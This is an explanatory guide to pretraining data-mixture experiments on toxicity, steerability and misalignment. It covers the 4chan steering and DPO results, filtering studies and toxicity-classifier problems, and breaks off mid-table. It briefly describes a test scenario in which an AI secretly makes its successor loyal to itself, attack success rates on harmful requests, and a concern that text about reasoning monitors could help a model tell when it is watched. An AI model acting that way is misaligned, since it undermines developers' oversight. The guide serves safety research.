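# How to design pretraining data-mixture experiments that measure alignment-relevant properties

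## What is a data-mixture experiment?

A data-mixture experiment trains several language models on different proportions of each kind of text, keeps everything else the same, and compares how the models behave. One model might learn from ordinary web pages alone, and another from web pages mixed with posts from an abusive internet forum. If nothing else differs, and the gap in their behaviour is too large to be chance, the change in text caused it. Developers mostly run these experiments to get more capability from a given amount of computing. More recently, some researchers have used them to study safety, such as whether abusive text makes a model abusive, or whether stories about treacherous machines make a model pick the treacherous option more often.

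### Training a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which ranges from one million to several billion in this field's experiments. Training runs the model on real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

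The standard score for the result is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in text kept out of training, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. With a probability of one quarter the loss would be about 1.39, and with a probability of one it would be zero.

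Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model predicts the next token across a huge and varied body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for the Allen Institute for AI's open models, and 100 billion for midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as a set of phases in which developers refine the data, adapt the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which usually falls) and lengthen the text that the model can take in at once. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training.

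These stages produce the base model, which continues a text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make it one, such as training it further on sample dialogues or on pairs of answers with the better one marked. In the safety study *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took models of 6.9 billion parameters through all the stages, with 500 billion tokens of pretraining, 50 billion of midtraining, and post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. They varied the pretraining and midtraining text and gave every model the same post-training.

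### Mixtures and the simplex

A domain is one kind of text, defined by its source, its topic or some property such as toxicity. A mixture lists the share of training tokens that comes from each domain. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) gives the default mixture of the Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains, as 24% web data, 9% Wikipedia, 4% GitHub (a site for sharing code) and so on. Formally, a mixture of *m* domains is a vector *p* = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ) of nonnegative shares that sum to one. A model that trains on *R* tokens gets *p*ᵢ × *R* of them from domain *i*.

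If the domains are web pages, code and forum posts, the mixture (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) with 20 billion training tokens means 14 billion tokens of web pages, 4 billion of code and 2 billion of forum posts. Every possible mixture of the three is a point in a triangle. The corners are single-domain mixtures, the edges are mixtures that leave one domain out, and the centre is an equal split. Mathematicians call this shape a simplex. It is a line segment for two domains and a tetrahedron for four. In general, it has one dimension fewer than there are domains, because the last share follows from the others.

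Because the shares sum to 1, raising one means lowering at least one other. Raising the forum share from 0.10 to 0.20, for example, requires taking 0.10 from web text, code, or both. With shares listed in the order (web, code, forum), taking it all from the web gives (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), taking it all from code gives (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), and shrinking both in proportion gives roughly (0.62, 0.18, 0.20). These are different experiments, so "the effect of more forum text" has no definite meaning until the experimenter specifies how the other shares were reduced.

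Statisticians knew about this difficulty long before language models existed. *What is a mixture design?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, uses the example of stainless steel, whose strength depends on the proportions of iron, copper, nickel and chromium, and warns that the fixed total complicates both the design and the analysis. For text, Dai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* that a model's loss on one domain also depends, in a complicated way, on the shares of the other domains. They attribute this partly to specialised skills from different domains competing for the model's limited capacity.

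### Train, fit, choose

Most current work follows a procedure that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, break into three steps:

1. Train a set of small models, called proxy models, each on a different mixture, and measure the outcome of interest for each.
2. Fit a function that takes a mixture and returns a predicted outcome.
3. Use the function to choose a mixture for a larger model, or to predict the outcome for mixtures that nobody has trained.

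Suppose the fitted function for a toxicity score is 20 × web + 2 × code + 60 × forum (the numbers are invented). The mixture (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) then has a predicted score of 14 + 0.4 + 6 = 20.4. Increasing the forum share by ten percentage points raises the predicted score to 24.4 if forum text replaces web text, and to 26.2 if it replaces code. The effect of adding forum text therefore depends on the difference between its coefficient and that of the text it replaces, not on the forum coefficient of 60 alone.

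Researchers first used the procedure to make models more capable. Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a proxy model of 280 million parameters, adjusting the share of each data source during training, and used it to set the mixture for a model of 8 billion parameters. The larger model reached its baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 models of one million parameters, each on a different mixture, and used a regression to pick the mixture for a model a thousand times larger.

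### The best mixture, or a map of all of them

Both of those projects ran experiments to find a good mixture. Measuring how a property changes as the mixture changes is a different problem, and researchers should train different models for it. The same distinction applies wherever trials are expensive. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that Bayesian optimisation chooses its next trial to try to beat the best result so far. Bayesian active learning uses the same machinery but chooses the trial where the fitted function is least certain, whether the predicted value there is good or bad.

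For safety, a map of how a model's behavior changes with the mixture is usually more useful than a search for the best mixture. A developer deciding how strictly to filter abusive text needs to know what happens at 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%, because the final mixture must also meet many other demands and is unlikely to be the safest one. The developer also needs to know how bad the results are when a filter fails, and a search for the best mixture has little reason to test those cases. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mixtures with between 0% and 25% of text from the forum 4chan. It ends by calling for a map of this kind, "a precise relationship between feature frequency and post-training steerability".

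The choice of trial mixtures determines how much a given number of runs can show about the effects of different mixtures. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) compared two ways of choosing them. One scattered the mixtures at random around the natural proportions of the data. The other pushed them to the extremes, so that almost every domain was either at its permitted maximum or absent. Both worked with 24 domains. With 288, the scattered mixtures had to stay so close to the natural one that the models' scores on a common-sense test varied only a fifth as much as under the extreme design, and no regression could get much from them even with 1,024 runs. The goal was to find the best mixture, and measuring each domain's effect well first led to a better one. A search that closes in on the best mixture early does not measure those effects well.

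### Why safety properties are harder to study than loss

The safety studies mainly measure four things. Toxicity is how abusive an automatic classifier rates a model's output. Steerability is how far an intervention (a prompt, a change to the model's internal activations, a round of fine-tuning) moves the model's behaviour in the intended direction. The misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model picks the option that the test's makers labelled misaligned. In one of the 4,174 scenarios that Tice and colleagues wrote, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's values instead of the developers'. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, often after an attacker has tuned the wording.

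All four are noisier than loss. Loss on a million tokens of held-out text averages a million small measurements, whereas a test of harmful requests may have a few hundred items, each scored yes or no. Li and colleagues used 200. If the true rate is 40%, the standard error on 200 independent requests is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, so two identical models could easily score five points apart. The tests themselves may also be poor. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small models many times and found that capability scores were mostly stable between runs, while measures of gender bias varied widely. They suspect unreliable benchmarks more than real differences in bias. It is worth finding out which is the cause, because a better test would fix an unreliable benchmark but wouldn't help with real differences between models, which require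 more training runs.

Safety properties may also depend on very little data. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the training tokens, and the base model's misalignment rate fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which they had written no such documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. A search built for capability gives a domain of that size little weight. RegMix, for example, bases its sampling on natural token counts so that no domain below 1% gets much emphasis, because a large model would run out of such text. That is reasonable in a capability search, but in a safety experiment it could remove the domain that matters.

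Post-training can change how the models rank. Tice and colleagues trained another model on data in which about 1% of the documents showed AI systems misbehaving. As a base model, it chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, against 45% for the baseline. After identical post-training, it chose that option less often than the baseline. The model trained on well-behaved examples still did better than the baseline after post-training, choosing the misaligned option 9% of the time against 34% when both ran with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. A ranking of base models is therefore weak evidence of how the finished assistants will rank, at least when the gap is a few points.

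### Mixtures, scale and replicates

Another reason to be careful with the gap between 51% and 45% is that Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. Their error bars measure how much the answers varied across eight wordings of the prompt, but not how much they would vary if the models were retrained.

Training involves random choices, mainly the initial parameter values and the order of the training text. A number called the seed determines them. A replicate is a complete run on the same mixture with a new seed, and researchers judge any difference between mixtures against the spread among replicates. Averages can hide much of this spread. The PolyPythias collection has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but on two of the tests, models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual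 answers (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Van der Wal and colleagues also flagged two of the fifty runs as outliers.

The experimenter has to choose which mixtures to train, how large the models should be and how many replicates each mixture gets, all within one budget. The number of runs is the number of mixtures times the number of replicates, and a run costs more with more parameters or more training tokens. Compute is usually measured in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip. Ettinger and colleagues price an H100-hour at $2.

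| | Li and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | about 1 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Cost of one run | at most 192 H100-hours | about 20,000 H100-hours |
| Main design | 6 mixtures, 2 seeds each | 4 mixtures, 1 seed each |
| Cost of 12 runs at $2 an hour | about $4,600 | about $480,000 |

One run at the larger size takes about as much compute as a hundred at the smaller, which is enough to train on fifty mixtures twice each or ten mixtures ten times each. A search for the best mixture tends to favour testing more mixtures over repeating runs. RegMix trained 512 small models, each on a different mixture, and relied on regression to average out the noise. An experiment that maps how a property changes with the mixture needs at least some replicates, because without them nobody can tell whether a bump in the curve comes from the data or from random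 variation between runs.

Cheap runs on small models are useful only if those models show the behaviour at all. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models can score at chance on some tests, with differences too small to distinguish from benchmark noise. Tice and colleagues chose several 6.9-billion-parameter models over fewer, more capable ones to cover more kinds of data. As a result, they had to measure misalignment with short two-option questions, because models of that size cannot manage the long tasks with tools that a more realistic test would require.

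## What happens to toxicity and steerability when toxic text is added?

Adding toxic text to pretraining data makes a base model more toxic, but it can also make the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. Li and colleagues found both effects in the same set of models by measuring each model before and after an intervention. Their experiment is small enough to follow in full and involves most of the design problems in this field.

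They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a filtered scrape of the web. The toxic text came from 4chan's /pol/ board, which *Generative Data Refinement*, a 2025 paper on rewriting harmful training data, describes as notorious for racist, sexist and obscene posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. It is unclear from these totals whether the percentages are shares of all tokens or only of the clean ones. They trained two models on each of the six mixtures, using different seeds.

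The amount of clean text stayed constant, so no model could do worse merely from seeing less of it. Li and colleagues raised the share of toxic text to 25% to make sure they passed the best share, if there was one. They don't recommend a share that high.

The added text had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, models trained on the same number of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% at a 20% share and 31.4% at 25%. As the share rose, the models also got steadily better at judging whether a passage was toxic.

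### Why more toxic text might help

The idea of adding toxic text came from earlier work on how post-training changes a model internally. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises that work as showing that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, leaves the internal mechanisms for toxic text in place and adds small changes that bypass them. Li and colleagues reasoned that if post-training can't remove the model's knowledge of toxicity, making that knowledge more distinct might help later interventions locate it.

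As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, with more abusive text lying further along a "toxicity" direction. A model has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. If toxic text is rare in training, the toxicity direction may overlap with those of more common, unrelated concepts, and pushing the activations away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

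Li and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

This is the absolute cosine of the angle between the concept's direction and the direction that overlaps with it most. It is 0 if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another.

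If three concepts lie in a plane with their lines spread evenly, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of only 0.17, while the other two have 0.94. Pushing the activations 10 units along one of the two close directions then also moves them 9.4 units along the other, whereas the same push along the third direction moves them only 1.7 units along either of the close two.

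There is a limit to how well *N* concepts can all be separated in *M* dimensions, because the largest entanglement can't fall below √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

Li and colleagues used a toy setup to test whether more data lowers entanglement. Three artificial sources each cycled through the same four symbols by a different rule, which gave 12 distinct sequences to serve as concepts. The model was a transformer (the standard design for language models) with four layers and only four dimensions for its main activations, so the 12 concepts had to overlap. For this setup, the formula gives a floor of 0.43. One source supplied less data than the others, and the amount varied across training sets. They trained ten models with different seeds on each set.

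Concepts from the well-represented sources had an entanglement of around 0.8. Those from the rare source started higher and fell towards that average as their data increased. The toy experiment therefore supports only the claim that more data reduces an underrepresented concept's entanglement to about the same level as the others'. It gives no reason to expect that the concept's entanglement will fall below average, or that adding still more data will do harm.

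### Looking for toxicity inside the models

Li and colleagues used probing on the real models. A probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from the activations in one part of a model. If it succeeds, that part represents the property in a linearly separable form.

They ran 8,960 passages from ToxiGen, a dataset of benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, through each model. At the last token of each passage, they recorded the activations of every attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. They then trained one probe per head to predict human toxicity ratings from those activations, using four fifths of the passages, and measured its accuracy on the rest.

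The probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the model trained with none. The average gain was small (95% confidence interval: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points), but more heads had very accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the best heads. In a separate check of the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words for the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about 6 for the model trained without it.

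The probes do not measure entanglement, because a probe on a head can separate toxic from harmless passages very well along a direction that also encodes something else, such as informality or the mention of a minority group. Li and colleagues report entanglement only for the toy models, so the inference from "easier to read" to "easier to change without side effects" depends on the results of their interventions.

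### Steering the activations

The main intervention was inference-time intervention, which some of the same researchers had introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. It leaves the model's parameters alone and changes its activations while it writes:

1. Train a probe on every attention head and rank the heads by accuracy.
2. Keep the best 30 and find the direction in each that separates toxic from non-toxic text.
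3. At each new token, shift the activations of those heads along that direction, away from toxicity.
4. Choose how far to shift them. Li and colleagues used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

Choosing heads by probe accuracy is not the only option. *CausalDetox* (2026), for example, selects them by a causal criterion instead.

Li and colleagues tested the steered models on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 100. They also measured cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, because a model steered into incoherence would produce little toxicity but be useless. Each table cell gives the ToxiGen score, the RealToxicityPrompts score and the loss, and lower is better for all three.

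| Intervention | Clean text only | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 31.15 / 2.60 | 49.50 / 46.08 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 / 31.00 / 2.62 | 29.07 / 24.84 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 24.83 / 2.63 | 16.25 / 20.09 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 20.41 / 2.72 | 8.19 / 14.28 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 13.33 / 2.88 | 2.63 / 7.11 / 3.23 |

The 4chan text raises the ToxiGen score by 8 points with no intervention, but lowers it by 3 points with the prompt and by 20 with weak steering. Experimenters would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the toxic text did harm depending on whether they tested only the base models or only the steered ones.

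The bottom row overstates the benefit. Strong steering lowers the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 2.63, compared with 19.82 for the clean model, but it also raises the loss to 3.23. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token is about 7.3% at a loss of 2.62 and about 4.0% at 3.23. The same setting raises the clean model's loss much less, so the bottom row does not compare the two models under equivalent treatment.

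Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer. With strong steering, the clean-text model has a loss of 2.88 and a ToxiGen score of 19.82. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85 and a ToxiGen score of 8.19, less than half as high. But the 4chan model has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scores 14.28 and the clean-text model scores 13.33 at the same settings.

With lighter steering, the 4chan model is still less toxic on both tests. At a loss of 2.65, linear interpolation between the clean model's weak and medium settings gives about 34.5 on ToxiGen and 24 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 16.25 and 20.09 for the 4chan model. The comparison with the prompt is simpler because the two models have identical losses, and the 4chan model is again less toxic on both tests.

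The gain is much larger on ToxiGen, possibly because Li and colleagues trained their head probes on ToxiGen passages. Steering directions taken from those probes would work best on ToxiGen, especially in a model with more accurate probes. Training the probes on one dataset and testing on another would show how much of the gain comes from this overlap.

### Fine-tuning instead of steering

Few commercial assistants use steering, so it matters whether adding toxic text to pretraining also helps ordinary post-training. Li and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and DPO. Each cell below gives the ToxiGen score followed by the RealToxicityPrompts score.

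| 4chan share | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 / 28.00 | 38.86 / 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 / 26.21 | 33.91 / 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 / 25.78 | 27.45 / 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 / 25.81 | 26.88 / 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 / 26.39 | 29.34 / 15.97 |

Supervised fine-tuning barely changed the clean model's toxicity scores, which had been 41.40 on ToxiGen and 31.15 on RealToxicityPrompts. It lowered the scores of the model with 10% 4chan text from 49.50 to 37.62 on ToxiGen and from 46.08 to 25.78 on RealToxicityPrompts. That model had started out more toxic, however, so it finished only about two points below the clean one. DPO also did little for the clean model, but it cut the 4chan model's scores to 27.45 and 13.02, with a loss of 2.73. Strong steering of the clean model reached about the same RealToxicityPrompts score, but with a higher loss of 2.88. The DPO result is better evidence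 for the hypothesis than the steering results on RealToxicityPrompts, because DPO doesn't depend on the probes.

The values in every column rise at 20% toxic text. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's. The toy experiment doesn't predict this rise, and Li and colleagues don't establish its cause. The location of the minimum is also uncertain. After DPO, the 10% and 15% models differ by 0.57 points on ToxiGen and by 0.17 in the other direction on RealToxicityPrompts, and two seeds per mixture are too few to resolve such small differences. Fitting a curve to the results for all the shares would use the data better than picking the lowest point. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models and datasets of this size, and tell developers to find their own by experiment.

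They also measured how often an automated attack got the models to comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 5 points, so the 7.5-point gap between the steered models could easily be chance. The two steered models also had different losses, 2.88 and 3.23, and a model that writes less coherently may fail to comply for that reason alone.

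These results all come from one model size and one toxic source. 4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. Its posts are short, conversational and full of slang, and they return to the same few political subjects. Some of the benefit may come from those features. Training models on a rewritten version of the same threads could help separate the causes, because the subjects and format would stay similar with much less abuse. *Generative Data Refinement* used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the same board, which brought their toxicity below that of conversations the model generated from scratch.

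### Earlier work on filtering and labelling

Two studies from 2023 had already found parts of this pattern. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters and varied, among other things, how strictly a classifier removed toxic documents. The strictest filter on C4 removed 39% of the text. Toxic output fell by 52%, but the models became 5% worse at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task, and 2.7% worse at answering questions.

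Longpre and colleagues warned that the loss in question answering might reflect the smaller amount of training text. They also tried the reverse filter, removing the least toxic 8% of documents. Identification improved by 1.4% and question answering by 1.7%, even though these models also had less text, but toxic output rose by 16%. They concluded that developers should use pretraining to teach models to recognise toxicity and use later methods to control toxic output. Li and colleagues tested that advice and kept the amount of clean text constant, so a loss of clean text could not explain their results.

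Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the toxic text but labelled it. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. A classifier scored each sentence, and a marker in front of the sentence showed whether it was acceptable. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of its output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, against 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining.

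Korbak and colleagues found that filtering also worked well. Pretraining normally and introducing the markers late, for the last 10% of the tokens or even the last half, worked less well. They took this as evidence against letting a model learn undesirable behaviour and then trying to make it unlearn it.

Korbak and colleagues changed when the model received feedback but not the amount of toxic text in ordinary pretraining, while Li and colleagues changed the amount of toxic text and kept the later treatment the same. Both results could therefore hold, even though Korbak's seems to conflict with adding unlabelled toxic text and suppressing it afterwards. The best method might be to add toxic text and label it from the start.

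Li and colleagues compared their approach with two earlier labelling schemes, which write a toxicity score or a short description into the training text. Models trained with these schemes scored 22.02 and 18.99 on ToxiGen, and 28.32 and 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts. Their own model with 10% 4chan text and weak steering did better on both tests and had a lower loss. They did not test combining labels with extra toxic text.

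### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment directly, at another size or with another toxic source. Several newer studies test related claims, but their results don't all agree.

The closest support comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, which is known to weaken refusals. Attacks then succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on unfiltered text, and 43.8% of the time against the model pretrained only on documents with the safest rating.

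They suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The safe-only model had also lost a good deal of ordinary factual text, however, so the five points may have more than one cause. Maini and colleagues got much larger gains by changing how the model met unsafe material:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
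| Safest documents and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with educational texts on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

A later study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied when such interventions began. Base models trained only on safe text throughout pretraining were the least safe. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training. With a decoding method that avoids text the model associates with an "unsafe" tag, including tagged unsafe text from the beginning worked best. Neither study found that safe text alone was enough, but neither tested the effect of adding increasing amounts of raw abusive text.

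Removing toxic text tends to look better in studies that measure models without any later intervention. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the total, from a small training set, and social bias fell significantly. Its control is worth copying. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent, so the effect came from removing toxicity rather than from shrinking the dataset. This agrees with the top row of the steering table, where the clean model is less toxic.

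*IF-Guide* (2025) finds the tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with an untreated model, and by up to a factor of three compared with methods such as DPO. DPO may be a weak baseline here, though, if the model had seen little toxic text. In the 4chan experiment, DPO barely changed the clean model but helped the models trained on toxic data far more. A direct comparison would need to apply suppression to one model and DPO to another that had seen a lot of toxic text.

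The most informative challenge comes from an experiment that filtered out knowledge rather than abuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, using three seeds for this refusal training. If a model needs to know a subject to be steered away from it, the filtered models should have done badly.

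When the filter removed individual medical tokens, the models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. When it removed whole documents, the models generalised poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So the removal method can determine the result, even when the aim is the same.

Rathi and Radford don't think this contradicts the toxicity findings. A model with no medical training can refuse by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to separate because abusive text consists largely of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless contexts. To check this, they tested whether probes could distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Models trained on filtered text had trouble with that distinction, although they could distinguish medicine from everything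 else. On this account, toxic examples help when the model has to make fine distinctions within familiar language, but are unnecessary when it only has to avoid a whole subject.

Removing a subject thoroughly can make a model less accurate on safe questions. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the 4chan study, trained 135-million-parameter models on text about an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which only text explaining how to cause a harmful effect counted as unsafe. When only the unsafe text was deleted, the models could still infer the same information from harmless statements about side effects, and fine-tuning on a benign task brought out harmful answers 43% of the time. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

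Tice and colleagues see their results on misaligned AI behaviour as agreeing with the finding that harmful examples can be useful, but they think developers may still need to filter out some kinds of text. For instance, detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model infer when it is being observed.

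## How should toxicity, steerability and misalignment be measured?

The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues showed that the choice of outcome can reverse a mixture experiment's conclusion. A usable outcome must be detectable in models of the size being tested. It should also vary smoothly with the mixture and not merely track general capability.

Small models can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its subject. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that early versions of its models were poor at choosing the letter of the right option even when they knew the answer. The model of about 400 million parameters got 20.8% of 500 MMLU questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Differences between mixtures on such a test would be weak evidence about the effects of the data.

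The metric should change smoothly because the experimenter has to fit a curve to results from only a few mixtures. Suppose a model's probability of choosing the misaligned option rises from 20% to 45% on every question. The average probability shows this rise, but the share of questions on which the model prefers the misaligned option stays at zero, and jumps to 100% only once the probability passes 50%.

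Capability confounds safety scores because a model too weak to write a useful answer also complies with few harmful requests. Experimenters therefore need to measure every model's capability and its loss on ordinary text alongside its safety, to check whether equally capable models still differ in safety.

### Toxicity scores

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. The model receives the first half and continues it for up to 20 tokens, 25 times over. A classifier rates each continuation from 0 to 1. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) defines three ways to summarise such ratings:

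- Average toxicity is the mean over all continuations.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst continuation of each prompt and averages those.
- Empirical probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation rated 0.5 or more.

Two sets of continuations can have the same mean toxicity score but different shares above a threshold. If every continuation scores 0.28, the mean is 0.28 and none exceeds 0.5. If a fifth score 1.0 and the rest score 0.10, the mean is still 0.28, but 20% exceed 0.5.

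The empirical probability also depends on the number of continuations. With 25 per prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. If all the prompts were equally risky, a toxicity rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce this result, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48. With 10 continuations per prompt, the same model would score 0.23. The measure also saturates at high rates. GPT-2 scored 0.88 on toxic prompts, equivalent to about 8% per continuation, and doubling that rate would raise the score only to 0.99. The mean toxicity score and the share of individual continuations that score above 0.5 are better outcomes for fitting a curve across mixtures.

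ToxiGen is used for two measurements. One tests whether a model recognises toxicity in the passages, so a high score is good. The other has the model continue the passages and scores how toxic its continuations are, so a high score is bad.

### Classifier errors and the end of Perspective API

Both toxicity tests in the 4chan study relied on Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Gehman and colleagues' own judgements agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. They still interpreted its score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute that interpretation in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore only a convention.

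Their review of 241 papers also collects evidence that Perspective is biased. The tool overrates the toxicity of African-American English, reclaimed slurs and harmless sentences that name an identity, such as "I am a gay man", and it misses implicit hatred. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

These biases may not cancel when the experimenter compares mixtures, because the mixture affects how often a model uses dialect or mentions minorities. Forum text, for example, could raise the score partly by changing what the model writes about. To check, the experimenter can have people label a few hundred outputs from the models at either end of the range, without telling them which model wrote each one, and compare the classifier's error rates between models. It is also wise to score outputs with a different classifier from the one that sorted the training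 text. Otherwise, abuse that the classifier misses will stay in the "clean" data and go unnoticed in the outputs too.

Scores from different years are not comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without assigning version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a public benchmark.

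Perspective is about to disappear in any case. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking usage requests in February. It offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues find no full replacement:

| Alternative | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Detoxify | Learned from Jigsaw's data, and rates profanity as toxic whatever the intent |
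| OpenAI's moderation service | The model behind its name can change without notice |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | The definition of harm depends on a prompt that each user writes |

They recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights. An experimenter can keep a copy of such a classifier and score every model with the same version. Saving all the generated text matters even more, because a better classifier can rescore it later. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which can be used for comparison with older work.

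### Steerability as a response to a dose

A toxicity score after steering depends on how toxic the model was before, how strong the intervention was and how much it damaged the text. Steerability should therefore mean the change in behaviour per unit of intervention, reported with any drop in fluency or increase in loss.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measure steerability as the slope of a line. They give a model a question with two options and subtract the other option's logit, the raw score the model converts to a probability, from the intended option's logit. They repeat this while adding a steering vector to the activations at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a straight line to the differences. With a slope of 0.8, each unit increase in strength multiplies the odds of the intended option by *e*⁰·⁸, or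 about 2.2.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because a model that starts more toxic has further to fall. Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds of a toxic continuation by exactly 1 in two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations before | 20% | 50% |
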